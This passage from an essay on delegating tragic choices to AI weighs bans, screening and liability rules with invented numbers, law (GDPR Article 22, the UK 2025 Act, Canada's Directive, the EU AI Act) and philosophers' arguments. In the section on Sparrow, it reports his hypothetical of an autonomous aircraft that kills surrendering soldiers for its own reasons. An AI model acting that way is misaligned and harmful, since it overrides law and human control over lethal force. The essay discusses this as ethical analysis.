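People who press the slippery-slope objection would dispute the figure of 40, because they expect permission to attract abuse. If there are n unwarranted proposals instead, a quarter of them get through and do 5n of harm, and the screening costs 60 + n. The score becomes

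480 − 5n − (60 + n) = 420 − 6n.

The score for screening reaches zero when n is 70. Above that, the ban does better and the objection succeeds. Free permission scores 600 − 20n, which beats screening only if n is 12 or less, because there is then too little abuse to justify the effort of screening and the loss of some good proposals.

The slippery-slope objection is therefore a claim about quantities, and showing that permission will attract some abuse, or that screening catches most of it, does not settle it. In this example, unwarranted proposals would have to rise by more than three quarters, from 40 to over 70, before a ban became the better policy.

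The result also depends heavily on how accurate the screening is:

| Warranted proposals passed | Unwarranted proposals stopped | Score with 40 unwarranted proposals | Ban does better if unwarranted proposals exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | +300 | 140 |
| 80% | 75% | +180 | 70 |
| 80% | 50% | −20 | 38 |
| 60% | 75% | +60 | 50 |
| 50% | 90% | +120 | 80 |
| 95% | 50% | +70 | 46 |

If 80 per cent of warranted proposals pass, a regulator who stops fewer than 21 of the 40 unwarranted ones does worse than a ban. The growth of a permission would do harm by reducing the number stopped. If officials start treating past approvals as precedents, the share of unwarranted proposals they stop might fall from 75 to 50 per cent, and the score would fall from +180 to −20 even if no more devious actors applied.

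A stricter regulator, who passes only half of the warranted proposals but stops 90 per cent of the unwarranted ones, scores 240 − 3n. This is lower than the original regulator's score when n is 40 but higher once n exceeds 60. So if abuse increases, it makes sense to tighten the screening before resorting to a ban.

The ban scores 0 only if everybody obeys it. Secret delegation counts against a ban, but only to the extent that a conditional permission would reduce it. Suppose 10 unwarranted delegations go ahead in secret, so that the ban scores −200. If the same people would also hide from the regulator under a conditional permission, both policies' scores fall by 200 and the threshold stays at 70. If the permission would bring them into the open, where the regulator can screen them along with everyone else, the threshold rises to 103.

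### Rules against case-by-case judgment

A ban is a bright line, a rule with a sharp boundary that leaves officials little to decide, whereas screening relies on their judgment in each case. An inspector enforcing a ban has to find out whether a machine made a decision that nobody answers for, but not whether two patients' claims were evenly balanced or whether the managers had good reason to trust the machine. This makes a ban easier to police and harder to evade by argument, because a director gains nothing by describing how painful the choice was.

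A bright line can also protect people from their own later judgment. Volokh quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who in 1985 compared rule-makers to people who keep no cigarettes in the house because they are trying to quit smoking. Rule-makers may foresee "weaker moments" when they will be unable or unwilling to apply a distinction they now understand. A regulator who would now see through the director's story about the ward might accept it after two years of budget cuts, when refusing would mean finding the money elsewhere. A law without exceptions would prevent the regulator from granting one then.

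Volokh is mainly concerned with protection from other people's later decisions, which a constitutional limit can provide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, a blog version of part of his article, adds two qualifications. A limit reassures people only as far as they trust the courts to enforce it, and it can itself start a slippery slope. For example, judges and voters who grow used to a constitutional right to own guns may later undo the modest gun controls that the right had made acceptable. Likewise, a constitutional right to a human decision about dismissal might reassure legislators enough to let machines allocate ventilators, but a court might later extend that right to patients.

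A bright-line rule can also distinguish between kinds of decision. Suppose the 100 proposals in the invented example come from two fields, one with 50 warranted proposals and 5 unwarranted ones, and the other with 10 warranted and 35 unwarranted. A government that freely permits delegation in the first field and bans it in the second scores 50 × 10 − 5 × 20 = +400 without any screening. Screening all 100 proposals scores only +180. The simpler rule scores higher because a proposal's field is a strong indicator of whether it is warranted.

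Organisations in the banned field would then try to pass off their proposals as part of the permitted one. Each unwarranted proposal that gets through this way causes a loss of 20, so if more than 11 of the 35 get through, the rule does worse than screening everything. A bright line works best where proposals are hard to mislabel.

### Disputed edges and hidden delegation

Bans are subject to the same vagueness that makes screening difficult. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* points out, even a rule that usually gives a clear result often leaves some uncertainty at its border. If the law bans decisions for which no human answers, no one has to decide which choices are tragic, but someone still has to decide whether a doctor who spends thirty seconds approving each of the machine's choices really answers for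 them.

A ban can also lead people to delegate in secret. An official who is forbidden to use a machine to assess claims can still paste a claimant's file into a chatbot and sign the result. Nobody then has a record of what the chatbot contributed, and the claimant does not know to ask. Conditions can have the same effect if they are too burdensome, but they at least give an honest official a lawful way to use the machine openly.

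Volokh also warns that voters may see the refusal of a first step as obstinate and react against it. If courts punished doctors for delegating even the clearest tragic choices, a legislature might respond by granting immunity for everything a hospital's machines do, which is the outcome the ban's supporters feared most.

These replies weaken the case for a general ban more than the case for narrow ones. For example, it is fairly clear what a rule against letting machines dismiss teachers would cover, and a dismissed teacher has good reason to find out who or what made the decision.

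### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

The invented example adds up benefits to doctors and harms to patients in the same units. This is awkward for Danaher, who thinks tragic choices are common partly because many values can't be measured on a common scale. He could reply that a government comparing policies needs only the kind of rough judgments that every health budget requires. Other philosophers reject adding up benefits and harms this way for some decisions, at least when machines kill people.

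Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Those reasons do not justify the killing, and a human who did the same would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow considers whether responsibility lies with the people who designed or programmed the system, the officer who ordered its use, or the machine. The more autonomous the machine is, the less the designers and the officer can predict or control what it does, and the less fair it is to blame them. Blaming the machine achieves nothing, because nobody can punish it.

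Sparrow then adds the premise that a just war requires someone to be able to bear responsibility for the deaths an army causes. He thinks accepting responsibility for killing an enemy is the least that respect requires, and that an army that fails to do so treats its enemies "like vermin". Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute a war crime without identifying a culprit. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

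This argument challenges the first premise of the slippery-slope objection, that society may permit some gaps. It does not predict a slope, and it would apply even if no devious actor ever took advantage of an autonomous weapon.

Sparrow accepts that nobody may be responsible for some accidental deaths in war. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the casualties, and he thinks this is also part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. The word "typically" makes his argument depend on how often gaps occur. Rao argues that they would be rare in *Why the Responsibility Gap is Not a Compelling Objection*, a student prize essay from 2023.

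Rao considers weapons with a fairly specific task, such as patrolling an area and attacking combatants only when international law allows it. If people deploy such a weapon knowing that it will probably commit war crimes, they are responsible for those crimes. If they do not know, they have often been negligent, because researchers have documented the common ways such systems fail. A developer can be at fault for not ruling out a known kind of failure, even if the particular failure was unpredictable. The remaining cases are freak accidents, which Rao compares to a gun misfiring. Rao admits that sufficiently careful checks may not be possible yet, but thinks this could justify only a delay, not a complete ban.

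Rao's argument is persuasive about machines that misidentify a target. It is less persuasive about Sparrow's example, in which the machine correctly identifies the surrendering soldiers and kills them for reasons of its own. Rao and Sparrow are largely discussing different kinds of machine, and a government could consistently permit the first kind and ban the second.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. But they think a person of sufficiently high standing could fill the gap by volunteering in advance to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the weapons do. Consent partly answers the objection that it is unfair to blame an officer, provided that the officer could have refused without losing their career.

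Sparrow also discusses a more familiar condition, that a human must approve every decision to use lethal force. He thinks this would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he doubts that armies would keep to it. Whatever makes autonomous weapons attractive also makes it attractive to let them choose their targets, and as the pace of battle increases, requiring a human to approve each attack becomes a disadvantage. This slippery-slope argument is fairly strong because it relies on military competition rather than vague words. It applies less to hospitals, where few allocation decisions have to happen within seconds and no enemy gains from a delay.

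Partway through *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow concludes that the criticisms he has examined so far do not show that using autonomous weapons would be wrong in certain constrained roles against particular kinds of target. He thinks, however, that their use against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He then turns to the foundations of just war theory for a deeper account of why killer robots seem wrong.

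His reasons in the earlier paper apply only partly to the ventilators. The family of a patient who did not get one also deserves to know who set the priorities and why. But the patient was killed by an illness, not by the hospital, and the hospital can give the family this explanation even if nobody deserves blame for the result.

### List's condition

List's proposal covers every high-stakes setting, but it is less strict than a ban because it lets a machine operate if someone can answer for what it does. List wants arrangements for AI systems similar to those for corporations. A company can do things, such as spilling oil, for which none of its employees is fully responsible, so society requires arrangements that make the company answer for them. A machine could bear responsibility itself only if it could make moral judgments and act on them, had the information it needed, and controlled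 its own choices. Otherwise its legal representatives would have to take full responsibility, backed by insurance or other assets if necessary. List wants to prevent companies from making risky decisions through a machine and then using its unpredictability as an excuse.

Waltermann, a researcher at Maastricht University, calls it a misconception that people could hide behind a legally responsible machine. The law could hold a machine responsible without releasing anybody else, just as it can hold a company responsible without excusing a director who committed fraud.

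In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* (2022), Michael Da Silva objects to both of List's options. Nobody knows how to build a machine with moral judgment, and patients could die waiting for one. Even the best health systems often misdiagnose and injure patients, so a machine that made fewer mistakes would be valuable even without moral judgment. Regulators could monitor it and withdraw it if it became dangerous. Da Silva also argues that making a representative fully liable is unfair, because the problem arises only where nobody is fully responsible. He accepts that people who run a company have agreed to answer for it, but nobody has the same relationship to a machine that keeps changing after its makers have sold it. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate injured patients without holding anyone liable.

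But insurance closes only the compensation gap. It doesn't stop a hospital director from blaming a machine to avoid responsibility, and it could make this easier, because compensated patients have less reason to ask questions. A law that picks a culprit after the harm is easier to call unfair than one that offers a licence to whoever volunteers for the liability. Da Silva anticipates this reply and answers that the only plausible volunteers have already agreed to be responsible for a company, so the rule would be ordinary corporate responsibility, not something special to AI. List could accept that and still get most of what he wants in practice.

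List's condition would be a fourth policy in the invented example. It keeps the speed and accuracy of warranted delegation but gives up the relief from unfair blame, since somebody has to answer for every outcome. If that relief accounts for r of the 10 points, the 60 warranted delegations are worth 60 × (10 − r). If the condition deterred every unwarranted delegation, it would beat screening as long as r was below 7. If 10 unwarranted delegations went ahead anyway, r would have to be below about 3.7. The condition is therefore attractive where organisations delegate mainly for speed or accuracy, and least attractive for tragic choices, where relief from blame is a large part of the reason to delegate.

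### Article 22 and the UK's 2025 Act

European lawmakers have tried both a ban with exceptions and permission with conditions. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

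The scope of this ban has caused disputes. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a bank relies on heavily in deciding whether to lend. If it had ruled otherwise, a bank and an agency could have avoided the ban by dividing the decision between them.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, also resisted and dropped the change from their first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April 2026, describes a second draft that keeps the prohibition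 but clarifies the exception for contracts, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

A bank can always employ people to assess loans, so on a strict reading automation is never necessary for a loan contract. The draft's clarification would rule out that reading and widen the exception without changing the ban's structure.

The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February and will then negotiate with the member states. Until they agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

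The United Kingdom started from almost the same text, as Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* notes, and has gone further. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and reports that it took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. The UK text of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out the safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant decision solely by machine must inform the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

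Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new rules for automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) allows organisations to make such decisions, "subject to some restrictions". One restriction prevents organisations from relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes for using personal data. The other concerns sensitive data, such as health data. A machine may use it to make a decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law.

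The UK still comes close to banning the use Danaher had in mind. A system that allocates ventilators has to use health data, and a patient who cannot breathe is unable to give explicit consent, so the hospital would need legal authority and a substantial public interest. An office that decides on aid from income records alone would only have to provide the safeguards. The restriction depends on the kind of data, which is easy to check but has little to do with whether a choice is tragic.

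Both laws apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a human. The ICO tries to make this difficult by requiring the human to review each decision before it takes effect, understand the system, and have the authority to change the result. Occasional spot checks or having designed the system are not enough. If a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, a manager who reviews the data before issuing a warning has made the decision. An algorithm that sets a factory worker's pay for each shift, with nobody reviewing it, makes that decision alone. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human took part, though a record may show that a doctor reviewed a case but not how much thought the doctor gave it.

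The Act also lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases count as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to stop organisations from hiring people just to press a button, or to declare fairly superficial checks meaningful and so free the decisions from the safeguards altogether.

Conditions cost money in practice as well as in the invented example. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* observes that organisations still have to meet a wide range of requirements under the looser rules, and a draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) includes the cost of becoming familiar with the ICO's guidance. The old ban also cost money, because organisations had to work out whether one of its exceptions applied.

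Britain's ban lasted less than eight years. A bright line in an ordinary statute lasts only until the legislature changes it, so it protects less against later pressure than a constitutional limit would. In the EU, by contrast, the ban gave its supporters something definite to defend, and the member states' April draft kept its structure. Two examples are too few to show how well bright lines withstand pressure, especially while the EU is still negotiating.

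Neither law requires an organisation to justify a delegation in the terms that matter to Danaher, by showing that its choice is tragic and that it is not trying to escape blame. The UK's safeguards also depend on the people affected noticing that a decision was wrong and challenging it, and some will lack the time, confidence or information to do so. Robodebt shows how slowly complaints can work even when many people make them. A regulator who examined proposals before they took effect could stop such a scheme sooner, but only with a workable test for telling good proposals from bad.

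## Deciding which decisions may be delegated

Danaher asks whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits of delegating it outweigh the loss of human agency. These two questions are a start on such a test, but the director who wants to close the unprofitable ward could answer yes to both without giving reasons, and publish the answers.

Somebody other than the director has to judge them. The hospital must supply most of the facts, because it knows its patients and its budget, but an assessor whom the hospital picks and pays has a reason to side with it. *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?* (Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky, 2025) argues that where institutions are weak, choosing committee members or auditors for public contracts partly by lottery can reduce the risk of corruption. A health ministry could likewise draw each assessor by lot from a list of qualified people.

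Danaher's second question is only about the loss of agency for the people who would otherwise decide. Patients may also lose the chance to put their case to a person. Patients and staff are often the first to know that a supposed dilemma is false, so they need to see the director's answers, and the evidence for them, in time to object.

The burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the assessor studies the accounts and still can't tell whether the hospital lacks the money for the ward or merely prefers to spend it elsewhere. The director wins if the patients have to disprove the dilemma, but loses if the hospital has to prove it. Requiring the hospital to prove it will deny relief to some honest hospitals, but a hospital can produce its own records far more easily than a patient can.

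### Six questions for a prior assessment

A prior assessment is a documented test that a proposed delegation must pass before it begins. Danaher's questions and the objections to them suggest that it should cover six points:

1. **Conflict.** Which moral claims conflict, and why does no law or accepted rule already rank them? Did the delegator create the shortage itself?
2. **Reliability.** How well does the system perform on this task, and how does it handle the trade-offs?
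3. **Interest.** Does the delegator profit from one outcome more than another?
4. **Contest.** Will the people affected know what happened, and can they challenge it in time to matter?
5. **Reversal.** Can the delegator undo a bad outcome, and can it take the whole class of decisions back from the machine?
6. **Lottery.** Would drawing lots do as well?

The assessment determines only whether society should accept a responsibility gap. If a proposal fails, people may still use the machine, provided that a person or an organisation answers for what it does. The benefits of a proposal that passes must still outweigh what people lose, under Danaher's second question.

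The reliability of a machine that makes tragic choices can't be measured in the usual way, because when neither patient's claim outweighs the other's, no answer is correct and nobody can count the machine's mistakes. An assessor can check its forecasts of survival and whether it follows the hospital's stated priorities. Neither check shows that those priorities are right, and the second is much harder if the system is opaque.

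The assessor asks about interest because motive can rarely be observed. The assessor can run last year's cases through the system and see whether it tends to choose patients who bring in more money. If it does, the hospital has to explain why. The explanation may be innocent, since richer patients may also be healthier and more likely to survive. Finding no such pattern doesn't prove good faith, because a director may want to escape blame whichever patient the machine chooses.

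### Why a lottery leaves little room to cheat

According to Danaher, the legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky argue that public institutions have often chosen at random between equally strong claims, and often should. Drawing lots lets an institution choose without judging whose life is worth more.

Offering a lottery also tests whether the delegator sincerely considers the options balanced. A hospital that calls two patients' claims evenly balanced loses nothing by drawing lots between them. If it insists on a machine, it presumably thinks some difference between the patients matters, and it should say which. The hospital could answer that claims can be hard to compare without being equal. This is reasonable when it has to weigh hundreds of considerations, but less convincing when it has to choose between two people with the same illness.

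When a system weighs hundreds of facts about each patient, a preference for some patients can be hidden in many of the weights. For example, a weight on home address can favour the well insured. A random draw between two patients uses no weights, and each has a one-half probability of being chosen, whichever patient the hospital prefers.

The parties do not even have to trust each other. *Large Scale Secure Sortition Part 1* (2021) imagines two football captains who each toss their own coin. One side wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Suppose one captain's coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other's is fair. The probability of a match is

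0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

So a hospital and a patients' representative could each toss a coin, and either could guarantee a fair draw by using a fair coin, as long as neither saw the other's result first. For larger draws, *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (Stern, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) provides open code for a randomisation tool that outsiders can trace and audit.

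Cheating is still possible before and after the draw. Filler and Brown (2005), in *Casting Lots*, object that officials make non-random decisions before a lottery, and that the lottery then masks how those decisions affect who gets what. A hospital could leave uninsured patients off the list, or repeat the draw until it liked the result. Both would be harder if the hospital had to publish the entry rules and fix the time of a single draw in advance. Filler and Brown also complain that lotteries ignore need and merit and can hide a decision to avoid hard choices, which is close to agency laundering. Lotteries are therefore suitable only when the competing claims are nearly equal.

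People may also dislike deciding by lottery. *Rituals of Reason* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2024) found an aversion to lotteries in allocation experiments. According to *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009), a judge who decides a case by tossing a coin commits one of the most serious forms of judicial misconduct, yet judges tend to tolerate random selection for military drafts. This may be because a court case is supposed to have a right answer, unlike the choice of whom to draft.

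### A ventilator, a budget and a job

The three cases below give very different answers to the six questions.

| Question | Ventilator for one of two similar patients | A hospital system's yearly budget | A company's screening of job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Yes, two equal claims | Yes, many unequal claims | Usually none |
| Reliability | Little to predict | Testable for forecasts, not for priorities | Testable, but past hiring is a poor standard |
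| Interest | Possible, if one patient is better insured | Likely | Likely |
| Contest | Hardly, in the time available | Yes, before the money goes out | Only if applicants learn what happened |
| Reversal | Not once a patient has died | Partly, the next year | Until someone fills the post |
| Lottery | Yes | No | Sometimes |

The assessor should recommend allocating the ventilator by lottery. Danaher himself suggests that someone who can save only one of two apparently equal patients might toss a coin, and a machine that weighed their characteristics would add only an opportunity for abuse.

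Assessors would disagree about how similar the patients have to be. Suppose one has a 60 per cent chance of surviving on the ventilator, the other has a 55 per cent chance, and neither will survive without it. Always choosing the first saves 0.6 lives per ventilator on average, and tossing a coin saves 0.575, so tossing a coin loses one more life in every 40 such choices. Some assessors would consider that reason enough to choose the first patient. Others would say that a five-point difference is too small to cancel the second patient's claim to be saved, or that the forecast could easily be wrong by more than that. If the hospital adopts the rule that the patient with the better chance always gets the ventilator, it can answer for that rule even if a machine applies it.

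The yearly budget is the case in which Danaher prefers a machine to a lottery. The conflict is real, but the other answers are less favourable to delegation. Managers may benefit from a particular division of the money. They also have months to decide, so patients' groups and departments can argue their case before a human board. A later budget can restore a ward's funding, but by then its nurses may have left.

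An assessor could reasonably approve a narrower proposal in which the machine forecasts demand and costs, and the board sets the priorities and answers for them. Someone who agrees with Danaher would object that this leaves the board with the burden that delegation was meant to remove. The objection has some merit if people blame board members unfairly for shortages. But explaining public priorities is a large part of such a board's job, and its members do not face a dying patient when they vote.

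The company fails at the first question. Interviewing only 20 of 500 applicants disappoints 480 people, but preferring a better-qualified applicant does not normally wrong a less qualified one. Munch and colleagues would still see a benefit in replacing Smith and Jones, the prejudiced recruiters. The company can get that benefit while taking responsibility for the machine's rejections itself, so no responsibility gap is needed. If 60 equally qualified people badly needed the work, assessors might disagree about whether the choice was tragic. The company could then draw lots for the 20 interviews.

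It is also hard for applicants to object, because they seldom learn why they were rejected. In Britain, the 2025 Act allows more decisions without human involvement. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls for Review of Automated Recruitment* reports that the ICO has asked employers to review their use of automated recruitment.

### Green's case against relying on a human overseer

A delegator who expects to fail an assessment may offer to put a human in charge of the machine. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that rely on this safeguard. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

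Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. When judges in several parts of the United States depart from the advice of risk-scoring systems, they often do so to detain people whom the system would release, and they are often harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Explanations may lead people to trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces the tendency to defer to machines but doesn't remove it. Green attributes these failures partly to the task itself. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials do, and then ask the same officials to catch the algorithms' errors.

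Some evidence does support human oversight. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and studies in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Green also found that none of the policies precisely defined meaningful involvement, but regulators have begun to define it. Under the Dutch data protection authority's guidance of July 2025, reviewers should consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, and interfaces must prevent automatic deference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a report on flawed assumptions about human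 oversight, which the EU's data protection supervisor published two months after the Dutch guidance. Some forms of oversight may therefore work, but an agency should have to show that its own form does.

Green's second complaint is that a human overseer makes a bad system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy such a system.

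Green also views the Loomis case differently from Rubel and colleagues, who praised the Wisconsin court for making judges give reasons independent of the COMPAS score. Green points out that the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show it to judges if it may not change the sentence. Both views can be right, because requiring judges to explain their sentences doesn't establish whether courts should use the software at all.

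Green proposes that agencies answer that question first, in two stages. An agency must begin by justifying the algorithm in writing. It has to show that the algorithm's use crosses no "red line", such as a ban on facial recognition by police, and then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision that needs little discretion can go mainly to a trustworthy algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. In mixed cases, humans decide by default, and the algorithm may help only as far as tests show that it improves their decisions. The agency has to run those tests in advance, preferably first with lay people and then with practitioners.

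The public or an elected body must then approve the justification before the agency may use the system. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments must report on any surveillance technology and get the City Council's approval after a public meeting. Green suggests that state and federal agencies use the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and responds to them.

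This supplies much of what Danaher's questions lack. The agency bears the burden of proof, leaders have to put their names to the choice, and outsiders see the reasons in time to object. However, approval by an elected body is weaker protection for unpopular groups, because a council may readily approve a system that is hard on welfare claimants.

Green's view conflicts more deeply with Danaher's. Green thinks algorithms suit pure prediction but not decisions that balance predictions against other factors, because balancing ambiguous and conflicting goals takes human discretion. Tragic choices require this balancing, so Green would keep for humans most of the decisions that Danaher most wants to hand over. Green is concerned with the quality of the decision and Danaher with the burden on whoever makes it, so an assessor has to decide how much worse a decision may be in order to spare someone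 from making it. When an exhausted doctor must choose between two similar patients, a lottery avoids the conflict, because discretion could do little to improve the decision.

### Canada's Directive and the EU's assessment

Canada has one of the older working procedures. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, a federal department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it puts an automated decision system into use. The rules cover systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department cannot avoid the rules by saying that its system only assists. *When Is a Decision Automated* recounts how Britain's Home Office made a similar argument for a tool that sorted visa applications, saying that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office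 agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear a challenge to it.

The assessment is a questionnaire. In the version that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described in May 2026, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points and 41 questions about precautions carry up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level:

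| Level | Score | Impact | Final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Machine may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Machine may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The last two columns follow the Directive as amended in 2023. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned to publish another revision in 2025, and under the 2026 guidance, the extent of human involvement still depends on the impact level.

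A department with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent, which puts it in Level III. If it takes enough precautions, the deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and the machine may decide alone. Rewarding precautions is sensible, but departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, so one that wants to avoid human involvement has an incentive to mark itself generously. The guidance also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for the questions about precautions, but for the questions about risk it rewards departments for not knowing the answer, when they should have to show that the risk is low.

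The 2023 text requires some outside review. At least one expert must review a Level II or III system, at least two must review a Level IV system, and the department must publish the review or a summary of it. But the department chooses the experts, who may be contractors it pays, and it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead. It must also consult its lawyers from the concept stage. This requirement might have stopped Robodebt if the lawyers had been told the truth about the scheme.

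The EU's version is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of its 2024 AI Act. Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must complete one before they first use most kinds of "high-risk" system. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, who it may affect and how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They then notify a supervisory authority, which does not have to approve the assessment. A separate article gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights organisation, examines this right as one of the legal remedies available to them.

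The Act originally required the assessment from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, the duty would have been in force for only four months, so Europe has no experience comparable to Canada's. Ljungholm (2026) doubts that supervisors have the training or resources to verify how complex algorithms work, and wants the assessment to cover all high-risk commercial uses.

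Neither procedure checks whether a choice is tragic. Canada's questionnaire comes closer to covering motive, because departments must state their reasons for automation and the benefits they expect. But those reasons are one of four topics in a part of the questionnaire worth at most 22 of the 169 points, and the guidance does not list a wish to avoid blame among the risks. The EU assessment covers what a system is for and whom it might harm, so an organisation could complete it honestly without revealing that it hoped to escape responsibility. Both procedures do require delegators to describe possible harm in advance, which makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody could have foreseen it.

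Both would also fail to cover most of the three cases. Canada's Directive binds federal institutions, so it does not apply to private employers or provincially funded hospitals. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2024) says that it also excludes systems supporting policy decisions, which would probably rule out a health budget even at federal level. The EU duty would cover a public hospital that used AI for emergency triage. It would probably not cover the budget, because the high-risk health care uses in the Act involve decisions about individuals. The Act treats job screening as high-risk but exempts most private employers from the assessment.

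### Decisions that people owe one another

Some philosophers would keep certain decisions away from machines no matter how well a proposal scored. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, published in *Philosophy of AI*, Susienka (2026) argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even when the AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts.

The argument concerns people whose relationship already carries duties, such as a judge and a defendant or a doctor and a patient. Susienka borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. When a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires a person to "bear the moral weight" of it, which means endorsing the decision for this particular individual while understanding what it will do to them. Susienka argues that a machine cannot do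 this because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. A judge who merely reads out a machine's verdict doesn't do it either.

The people who delegate also lose something. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a defendant keeps facing the question of whether the law is right. Citizens who leave such matters to machines may stop feeling responsible for their society. Susienka draws on John Dewey, who thought democracy depends on people's sense that they have a real part in shaping it.

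This directly challenges Danaher, who wants to relieve doctors of the same burden because it harms them. Susienka thinks that a life-changing decision about another person ought to affect whoever makes it. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the doctor should also face lawsuits or public anger for an unavoidable death. A doctor could draw lots between two patients, explain to both families why, and stay with the patient who lost. Neither patient would be treated as a mere entry in a database, and nobody would need to blame the doctor for the result.

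Susienka's argument is most persuasive about criminal sentences. Sentencing someone means judging what they have done, and a defendant can reasonably want that judgment to come from somebody able to understand it. A patient who doesn't get a ventilator has not been judged in this way, and may care more about an accurate forecast than about who made it. Susienka also sets aside decisions that people must make in seconds and concentrates on those that leave them time to decide.

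Susienka concedes that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, for example where human decisions would come too late, and does not want to deny AI judges to people who prefer them because human judges have treated their group unfairly. So the argument identifies a loss, and a legislature that wants an absolute exclusion needs a further reason to think that the loss outweighs any gain in speed or accuracy. Susienka leaves the boundaries to public debate and expects them to protect decisions about liberty, health and relationships. (Susienka counts the legal scholar Aziz Huq among the supporters of a right to a human decision, but Green cites the same article for the view that a general right may be inadvisable.)

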